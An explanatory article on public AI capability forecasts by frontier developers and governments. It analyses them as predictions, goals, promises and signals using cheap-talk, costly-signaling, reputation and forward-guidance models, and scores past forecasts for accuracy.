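# Public AI capability forecasts as commitments, signals and causes of racing

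## What do AI developers and governments predict?

A capability forecast is a public statement that artificial intelligence will be able to do a specific thing, usually by a specific date. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, frequently make such statements in essays, interviews, conference talks and product launches. The best-known forecasters lead or founded those companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Governments also make public statements about the future of AI, often by setting targets for their own countries.

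Three terms recur in these predictions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though each company defines the threshold differently. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. The singularity is a vaguer term, which Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, described on the Forum's podcast in early 2026 as a hypothetical point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can understand or control.

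In a Davos session that January, carried by the same podcast, Amodei predicted that developers would build models that are good at coding and AI research, use them to build the next generation faster, and then repeat the process. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. Because chip manufacturing and training time are harder to speed up, he said this loop could take a few years to close, but he found it hard to see how it could take longer. Hassabis was more cautious. He argued that people can verify code and mathematics but may have to test a new chemical compound by experiment, and that models still could not come up with a good question or theory. The two men had much the same evidence but differed over how long these obstacles would last.

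### Four kinds of statement

News reports tend to file anything an AI executive says about the future under "prediction". At least four different things end up there.

In May 2026 Hassabis said he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI*. This is a prediction, a claim about the world that will turn out true or false whoever builds the system, and it doesn't commit Hassabis to doing anything.

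A dated goal describes the speaker's own plan. "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher," Altman said in October 2025, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* recorded. OpenAI controls how much money and effort it puts into that goal, though not whether the research succeeds. If March 2028 passes without such a system, Altman will have missed a target, but he will not have said anything false. (OpenAI had paired the goal with a nearer one, an AI "research intern" by 2026, which Altman declared met in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.)

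A promise concerns the speaker's future conduct, which the speaker controls. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this absurdly little, and compared it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The promise still differs from a forecast such as "AGI around 2030", because Anthropic can break it.

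A demonstration is a finished model that other people can try. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) lists tasks the company had shown or said the model could do, including formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and filling in a draft tax return. Customers could soon check these abilities for themselves, but they could not check the claim that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made when he closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

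### Who predicts what

The newest statements are often the least precise. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December 2026. He gave no date, and said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. A few days earlier, he had forecast that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of and would discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models able to do things that people cannot.

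Amodei's clearest dated forecast depends on AI's scaling laws, the observed regularity that models grow more capable as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if those laws hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He published that in June, which puts the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added a longer-range claim about medicine.

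Hassabis's forecast seems to have moved the most. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he predicted it in three to five years, and in October in two to three. Some of that shortening is only time passing. Three to five years from June 2026 is mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029, so the near end of his window moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty. Kanchwala writes in *'It's Soon'* that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, so these shifts are approximate.

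In a video made just after SpaceX's stock market debut in June 2026, Musk predicted that AI and robots will make so many goods that money will lose its relevance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Zuckerberg's entry in the table, from his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, is the oldest of the executives' entries. The government entry is China's 2017 AI development plan, which sets a goal for the country's standing and contains little about what AI itself will be able to do.

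| Speaker | Date of statement | Target | Date given for the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 6 December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | none | Sanders |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI that could "cure most major diseases" | "in the next 5–10 years" | Amodei |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "a year or two", if scaling laws hold | Amodei |
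| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI: "It's soon" | two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Elon Musk, xAI founder | June 2026 | "money will stop being relevant" | "at some point in the future" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | "superintelligence is now in sight" | none | his essay |
| China's State Council | July 2017 | China as the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 2030 | its AI development plan |

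### Why the dates are hard to compare

In September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In October, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. Astra was already on the market and Hassabis could examine it, so the two disagree at least partly about what counts as AGI.

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which TIME illustrated with a system that could run a complex coding project from start to finish or write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed Einstein Test is whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that could do most paid work might still fail this test. A World Economic Forum council on AGI uses a looser working definition, human-like cognitive performance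 in a range of digital settings, and Larsen said in early 2026 that some systems already met it to some extent. Depending on the definition, AGI had partly arrived by early 2026, arrived with Astra, or is due around 2028 or 2029.

Altman's claims about the singularity have shifted, and no change of definition explains the shift. In July 2026 he said that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), but by December he said that humanity was on the eve of it. With no agreed threshold, nobody can say which claim was mistaken. His March 2028 goal of a "true" automated researcher seems meant to avoid this problem. He said he would rather define an automated researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". That goal is easier to check, although people will still argue over what counts as "true".

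OpenAI once had a contractual reason to be careful with the term "AGI", because the arrival of AGI was a trigger in its agreement with Microsoft. The agreement no longer includes that trigger. Brockman told reporters that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this remark as proof that the term had become marketing. That is a columnist's opinion, but it fits OpenAI's incentives, since the company can now announce AGI without setting off a legal dispute.

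Speakers also differ in how sure they claim to be, so their forecasts aren't directly comparable even when listed in the same table. Hassabis's older forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. His newer one gives only a range of years, and it is unclear whether he means that AGI will almost certainly arrive within that range or only that the range is his best guess. Amodei's "likely" depends on the scaling laws holding.

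### Who is listening

Investors can respond fastest. They can buy or sell shares, join a funding round, lend money for data centres, or wait until a product earns revenue.

Governments have more tools and use them more slowly. They can fund research, restrict chip exports, require tests or reports, or pass laws. Amodei complained in June that policymakers had long judged AI by what it could do at the time, which made it hard to interest them in what it would do later. Hassabis has said that he chose provocative words partly to get governments to prepare. Governments' powers at the moment of a launch are modest. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that when Brockman declared the AGI era, the US pre-release review he cited was voluntary and expressly not a form of preclearance, and Europe had no pre-release check at all.

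Developers who learn that a competitor is ahead or advancing fast can speed up (pursuit), or they can slow down or give up (deterrence). They can also match a competitor's restraint or respond publicly. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that on 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligent AI may become relative to people.

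Speakers can rarely address only one of these audiences. Altman made his December remarks, including a call for government limits on AI, on a venture capital firm's podcast. Three months earlier, at a G20 summit for technology ministers, he had warned about coming models in an interview that investors and rivals could also read.

### Why cause is hard to prove

A government might fund an AI programme a month after a famous forecast. The forecast caused that decision only if the government would have acted differently without it, given the same progress in AI. Nobody can observe what the government would have done, and forecasts usually coincide with other events that could have influenced the decision.

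In the week of 2 September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models. On Wednesday, Altman told reporters that much more capable models were coming soon, and on Thursday OpenAI released Astra. If a fund manager bought AI shares on Friday, we couldn't tell from the timing which of these events prompted the purchase.

Cause and effect are no easier to separate at the end of November. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei's essay combined the 14-day wait, proposals for legislation and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for the company's next model. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), citing Reuters, put the shares up about 8% that morning,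 at $98.85, after a dip below the $83 offer price the week before. Those figures imply a price of roughly $91.50 before the rise, so the shares had already recovered more than $8 from their low before investors read the essay. Investors may have liked the essay, or the recovery may simply have continued. The timing of Altman's statement is also ambiguous, because it came hours after Amodei's essay but also on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, a natural day for OpenAI to publish something.

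AI progress is a harder confounder, because it can cause both the forecast and the reaction. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and gave this as a reason for his call to slow down. In May, Hassabis attributed his growing confidence partly to AI agents that already worked. A minister or a rival who watched the same agents could have reached the same conclusion without hearing either man.

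A forecast can be older than the article that reports it. Fortune ran Altman's 2030 prediction on 21 June 2026 under a new headline, and noted at the end of the article that a version had first appeared in September 2025. A study of share prices around the June date would test the effect of news that was nine months old.

A forecast could still have an effect of its own if the speaker knows something that outsiders do not. Altman sees models months before the public does, and at the G20 summit he asked ministers to trust him on that basis. "Take our word for it," he told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). The ministers could not inspect an unreleased model, so they had to decide how far to believe Altman, whose company would gain if they did.

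## When can a statement that costs nothing change what others do?

Altman knew more than the G20 ministers he addressed and stood to gain if they believed him. Economists have studied speakers in this position since the early 1980s. They call a statement like his cheap talk because it costs nothing to make, can't be verified at the time, and binds nobody.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can matter even though it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, because people act on what they hear and their actions matter to the speaker. In the paper's example, a company, Rayco, must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can simply ask her. If instead the demanding job pays better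 and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, Sally will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

Chief executives who forecast AI progress probably sit somewhere between these two cases. One who privately expects AGI in 2035 may prefer that investors expect it in 2031, since a nearer date helps raise money and hire staff. He would not want them to expect it next spring, because they would soon find out his forecast was wrong.

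### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between a speaker and listeners whose interests partly align. In the standard example of their model, applied here to AI forecasts, the true pace of AI progress is a number *t* between 0 (very slow) and 1 (very fast), and listeners initially consider every value equally likely. The speaker knows *t* and sends a message, and listeners then act on their estimate of *t*. Listeners do best when the estimate equals *t*, while the speaker does best when it equals *t* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias, which everyone knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and its own ideal.

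Precise reports cannot work here. If listeners believed an exact number, the speaker would add *b* to the truth. If listeners then subtracted *b*, the speaker would add 2*b*, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour given what the others do, the speaker reveals only which of several intervals contains *t*. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

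A speaker whose *t* lies on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or speakers near the boundary would switch. Listeners respond to a message by acting on the midpoint of its interval, so *t* + *b* at the boundary must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two adjacent intervals. Each interval must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *d*, then *N* intervals cover a total length of *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Because *d* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

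| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Listeners act as if the pace were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5, whatever the speaker says |

With a bias of 0.1, the speaker can credibly say only "slow" (below 0.3) or "fast" (above 0.3). Listeners act on 0.15 if they hear "slow" and 0.65 if they hear "fast". A speaker at exactly 0.3 would like them to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so is indifferent between the two messages. Below 0.3, the speaker would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "fast" would move listeners too far. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the speaker says "fast" whatever the truth, so listeners keep their prior beliefs.

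When a chief executive gains from short timelines, a statement that progress is slow should shift listeners' beliefs more than a statement that it is fast. Without any message, listeners act on an estimate of 0.5. If the executive's bias is 0.1, "fast" raises that estimate by 0.15 and "slow" lowers it by 0.35. On this reasoning, Hassabis's remark in Davos that models could not yet come up with a good question or theory deserves more weight than a remark of his that AGI is near. A specific forecast from such a speaker ("two to three years") should also move listeners only about as much as the word "soon".

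Exaggeration also does not raise listeners' estimates on average. They hear "slow" 30% of the time and estimate 0.15, and hear "fast" 70% of the time and estimate 0.65. The average is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as before the message. Both the speaker and the listeners would be better off if more precise messages were credible, but the speaker's bias prevents this.

These results depend on assumptions that fit AI forecasting imperfectly. Listeners have to know the size of the bias. An investor who underestimates how much a developer gains from excitement will discount its forecasts too little, and exaggeration will then work. The speaker also has to know the truth, but Altman and Amodei know only their unreleased models and are guessing about 2030 like everyone else. There is also always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore every message, so the speaker has no reason to make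 any of them informative. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd between people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

### When investors and regulators hear the same sentence

A chief executive's forecast usually reaches several audiences at once, which use it differently. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how the presence of one audience affects what a speaker can credibly tell another. In their model, one of two states is true, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker gains or loses depending on whether each audience acts on the truth.

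In this example, a developer knows whether progress will be fast or slow. Whichever is true, it wants investors to expect fast progress and regulators to expect slow progress. The table uses invented numbers for how much better off the developer is when an audience acts on the truth instead of its opposite.

| The truth | Investors | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will be fast | +3 | −1 | +2 |
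| Progress will be slow | −1 | +2 | +1 |

In private, the developer would lie to investors whenever progress was slow and to regulators whenever progress was fast, so neither should believe what it says. In public, its gains and losses with the two audiences add up, and it does best by telling the truth whether progress is slow or fast. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples include a firm that would always claim to be profitable if it spoke only to a bond-rating agency, and always claim to be unprofitable if it spoke only to a trade union.

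This result is fragile. If misleading investors about slow progress were worth 3 instead of 1, the bottom total would fall to −1, the developer would announce fast progress every time, and nobody would learn anything from the announcement. Besides facing opposed audiences, the developer has to care more about investors when progress is fast and more about regulators when it is slow. This may be the case, since capital is worth most to a company whose models are about to improve quickly. But strict rules might also hurt that company most, which would remove the incentive to announce truthfully.

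An additional audience can also make a speaker less honest. Suppose a developer wants regulators to know the truth so that their rules will fit. It will tell them in private. In public, its wish to impress investors may outweigh its wish to inform regulators, and then neither audience can learn anything from the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that letters of recommendation work the same way, since a writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter. If the temptation to mislead investors is small, the regulators' presence instead keeps the public statement honest. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience privately will also be honest with both in public, but this result depends on there being only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three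 and found cases where private talk is informative and public talk is not.

It isn't obvious that AI developers want regulators to expect slow progress, since both Hassabis and Amodei have tried to get governments to look ahead. If a developer wants everyone to expect fast progress, having regulators as a second audience doesn't restrain it, because it has the same reason to exaggerate to both audiences.

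A developer can also benefit from being vague. Suppose that investors go on investing and regulators go on waiting if the developer says nothing definite. With the numbers in the table, the developer then gets 3 from vagueness and 2 from the truth when progress is fast, and 2 and 1 when progress is slow. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who has one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay only while she has hope. The boss does best by not revealing the choice. Altman's undated "eve of the singularity" is similarly convenient, although he may simply not know the date.

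Some laboratory evidence suggests that audiences matter in roughly this way. In experiments with such games, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that senders passed on more information when the theory allows an honest equilibrium. Adding another listener changed what the sender told the first one.

### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too expensive for the sender if the message were false. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker gets the schooling, because it costs 0.75 and raises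 their pay by 1. A less productive worker does not, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their schooling, even if it taught them nothing.

A costly signal works because it costs some people more than others, and that difference matters more than the size of the cost. In the version of signaling that Kurlat and Scheuer use, education is pure waste, but it costs more for less productive workers. If it cost all workers the same, either all of them would buy it or none would.

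Data centres look like a signal of this type. A developer that privately expected slow progress would expect to lose money on a data centre that pays for itself only if AI becomes far more capable, so building one suggests that the developer believes its own forecast. The signal is weaker because data centres also serve today's customers, and a sceptical developer would buy some of the same equipment. A more basic limit is that Spence's workers know how productive they are, whereas no developer knows when AGI will arrive. Spending can therefore help show that a forecast is sincere, but not that it is correct.

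Political scientists took up Spence's idea because governments in a crisis have strong reasons to bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat or promise believable. The leader can "sink costs" by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by making a public statement that will bring punishment at home if he backs down. A leader who ties hands loses nothing if he keeps his word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal.

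One example of tying hands from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is a public pledge to test and evaluate AI models. A company or government that makes such a pledge loses something only if it breaks the pledge. CSET's example of sunk costs is a licensing or registration requirement for AI systems, which imposes costs from the start.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on what the signaller does later. Separating these differences gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs are incurred in the future whatever the signaller does later, as when the United States must pay every year to maintain a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the signaller can recover them by doing what was promised. The table gives AI examples in each cell.

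| | Cost is the same whatever the speaker does | Cost depends on the speaker keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls now | Sunk: fees and paperwork to register a model | Reducible: a data centre that earns its price back only if the developer builds the AI it promised |
| Falls later | Installment: a fixed contract to pay for computing power for years | Tied hands: a public pledge to test models before release |

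Quek then ran experiments to test which of these signals people believe. Sunk, installment and tied-hands signals were no more credible than free ones when the cost was low, and became much more credible only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were small. Häggström's scorn for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a modest gesture, fits these results, though he is a single reader and Quek was testing threats and promises between states.

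Real signals also tend to combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilising troops does both, because it is expensive and also raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects. The same worry applies to data centres, which cost money and also strengthen their owner against rivals. A developer might build one for the advantage alone and let others read it as confidence in a forecast.

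*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today may not deter the United States once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, since the people in charge and their aims may change. An aggressive government could sound restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. Ordinary audience costs may not be enough to stop it, partly because American voters might not mind their government breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which adversaries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether America would abuse it, because a smaller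 reassurance might then be enough.

A similar doubt applies to a company's promise to hold back a model once it becomes dangerous, because the reward for breaking the promise will be largest at that point.

### Speakers who will have to speak again

The models of cheap talk above cover one conversation, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis forecast several times a year, and someone who will need to be believed next year has a reason to be accurate now. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and can learn about them only from the speaker's conduct. The speaker benefits from building a record of accurate and useful information, but can also benefit, at some point, from exploiting the trust that record earned. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the typical pattern in such models: the speaker builds trust early and exploits it later,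 which destroys it.

A much cruder example than Sobel's shows the trade-off between staying honest and exaggerating once. Suppose being believed is worth 1 a year to an honest speaker, and one successful exaggeration is worth 4 but means nobody believes the speaker again. Let δ be the weight the speaker gives next year relative to this one. Staying honest for good is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 4 only if δ is above 0.75.

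Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end. A founder might think there is a 30% chance each year that someone wins the AI race for good, after which nobody will care about old forecasts. That founder's δ is at most 0.7, which is low enough that exploiting a good reputation now is worth more than keeping it. Reputation therefore does least to restrain the people who expect AGI soonest. They may not need to exaggerate the pace of progress, since they already think it is fast, but they have the same incentive to break their promises.

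Reputation is also a weaker check on speakers when feedback is slow. A forecast for 2030 can't be added to a speaker's accuracy record for years. A nearer goal that listeners can check, such as Altman's goal for March 2028, puts more of the speaker's reputation at risk.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that speakers protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader had private information about the returns and could advise the others whether to invest. Investment paid best if everyone joined in, and it often benefited the leader more than the followers, so the leader's position was reasonably similar to that of a chief executive addressing the market. Leaders sometimes refrained from advising investment, even though it might have earned them money, because they wanted followers to believe them later.

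Experts who care about their reputation can still give imprecise forecasts. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) studied experts whose only aim is to look well informed. These experts have no stake in how the facts turn out, yet they can credibly convey only the direction of what they know, not its strength. As a result, their forecasts are less precise than honest ones would be, and clients are slow to learn which experts are good.

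### Predicting and promising

Central banks, like AI developers, talk about a future that they partly control, and economists have studied their statements in detail. In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said it expected interest rates to stay exceptionally low until at least late 2014. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to read this statement. It might have been a forecast that the economy would be weak until then, which would lead the committee to keep rates low. The paper calls this Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi. Or it might have been a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. The paper calls this Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

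A central bank's forecast helps if the bank knows something that the public doesn't. A promise to keep rates low can help even if both know the same things, because people who expect low rates later will spend more now. But once they have spent the money, the bank already has the benefit and would rather raise rates to control inflation. If the public expects this, the promise has no effect in the first place. Odysseus was tied to the mast, but Campbell and colleagues note that central bankers have only their reputation for accuracy and honesty to bind them.

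They also found a way to tell which reading the public had adopted. People who take a surprise hint of higher rates as a decision by the Fed to be stricter should expect higher unemployment and lower inflation. Between 1994 and 2007, professional forecasters instead lowered their unemployment forecasts and raised their inflation forecasts after such surprises. They seem to have concluded that the Fed had good news about the economy that they lacked. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attributed these responses entirely to Delphic guidance. Promises may have worked later. From about the end of 2011, when the Fed began to attach calendar dates to its guidance, they estimate that its Odyssean guidance raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to target.

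Hassabis's "AGI around 2030" is Delphic (a forecast), so it should influence listeners only to the extent that they think he knows something they don't. Amodei's 14-day wait is Odyssean (a commitment). It has the usual weakness of commitments, since Anthropic will be most tempted to use a new model for research when that model is unusually good. Altman's March 2028 goal is as ambiguous as the Federal Reserve's "late 2014" guidance was. Investors may take it as a plan backed by money or as a guess about how fast the research will go.

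Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between signals and commitments. A signal reveals what a speaker already believes or intends, while a commitment changes what the speaker will later find worthwhile to do. A forecast could be either or both, but is often neither. The following questions help determine which.

1. Could a speaker who believed the opposite have said the same thing just as cheaply? If so, it is talk. A podcast remark about the singularity costs Altman the same whatever he thinks.
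2. Can outsiders check it now? *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where speakers can keep information back but cannot lie about it. GPT-6 Astra's abilities pass this test, and Brockman's announcement of the AGI era does not.
3. Is there a date, and a result that would plainly count as failure? Without both, nobody can hold the speaker to anything, and reputation has nothing to work on.
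4. Would anyone notice a breach, and would they punish it? Anthropic's 14-day wait takes place inside the company, so the public would have to hear of a breach from staff or from an outsider with access.
5. Will the penalty still exceed the gain on the day the speaker is tempted? Patell and Guest's power shift problem and the Fed's difficulty with low rates both come down to this. A penalty that looks severe on the day of the promise may be small by then.
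6. If listeners believe the statement, does the speaker then want to carry it out? Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, hoping to eat with him, needs no penalty to keep her there. Free talk of this type can change what people do, but a promise to slow down while competitors also slow down is harder to trust, because each developer would like the others to believe it whether or not it means to slow down itself.

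## How accurate have the forecasts been, and what does a wrong one cost?

In 2024 and 2025, developers made several forecasts with dates attached, and the main ones have come due or soon will. Outsiders have checked some of the results. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested one forecast in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* repeats figures that Anthropic published about itself in June 2026. In the widest review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored company leaders, researchers, professional forecasters and himself.

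| Speaker and date | Words | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce", with a marked effect on what companies produce | End of 2025 | Too hedged to fail; little measurable effect by the deadline | Todd |
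| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic | Redwood Research |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | in 12 months there "may" be a world where "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed at Anthropic, though not by much | *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open, but Amodei has since given a later date | Amodei, June 2026 |

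Musk made his forecast to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that the forecast brought forward Musk's earlier estimate. Within days Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, offered Musk a $1 million bet against it, and another man raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not reply. A bet would have cost him money if the forecast was wrong, although $1 million is a small sum for Musk, and Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either.

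A few weeks after Musk's deadline, Hassabis said in Davos that models could not yet come up with a good question or theory. Musk never specified what AI would be smarter at, though, so his forecast can be read in more than one way. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, although the result still awaited formal validation in October. If it holds, a forecast about mathematics with the same deadline would have been about nine months early.

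Altman said "may", so nothing could have proved him wrong. If we judge him by the spirit of the sentence, the record is mixed. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters had expected (4%) but still a small share, and there was still no large effect on GDP or employment in October 2026. The one company whose output plainly changed is an AI developer, Anthropic, where by June 2026 the typical engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

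### How late was the 90%?

Whether Amodei's code forecast was accurate depends on whose code he meant. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which preserved the wording, quotes a report that took him to mean software in general. On that reading the forecast failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged it nowhere near true across the industry when the six months ended.

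Redwood Research tested the most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast, that he meant only Anthropic. By then he had told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, something that news reports fairly summarised as AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research concluded that AI wasn't writing 90% of the code there either. In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into its codebase. If that means less than 90%, the forecast was at least nine months late even for Amodei's own company.

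The most favorable assessment came from Daring Fireball, a technology blog whose author had saved the quotation a year earlier, expecting to mock it. In March 2026 he guessed that AI was by then generating 90% or more of all lines of code written on a given day. He had no count to support this, and companies don't keep every line that a model generates. But if he was right, the forecast came true about six months late.

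Todd proposes a rule of thumb that if a company leader says something will happen in six months, it can be expected in six to 18 months. Amodei's code forecast fits this rule, as it took about 12 months to come true on the blogger's reading and more than 15 on Anthropic's own measure.

### Holding the definition still

Anthropic's submission to the White House is harder to score, because its deadline is still a few months away. It sets a demanding target, which Amodei repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*: a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, build difficult codebases from scratch, and use every interface available to a person working online. AI has met the condition about theorems. In June 2026 Amodei evidently thought it had not met the rest, since he put powerful AI a year or two away if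 the scaling laws held. In the 15 months between the two statements, the middle of the forecast window moved back by roughly a year, from about the start of 2027 to about the end.

Critics sometimes say a forecast has slipped when they are comparing two different targets. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person. People later cited this as an AGI forecast that he had quietly postponed. But it described a far lower level of ability than that of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and models arguably reached it on time.

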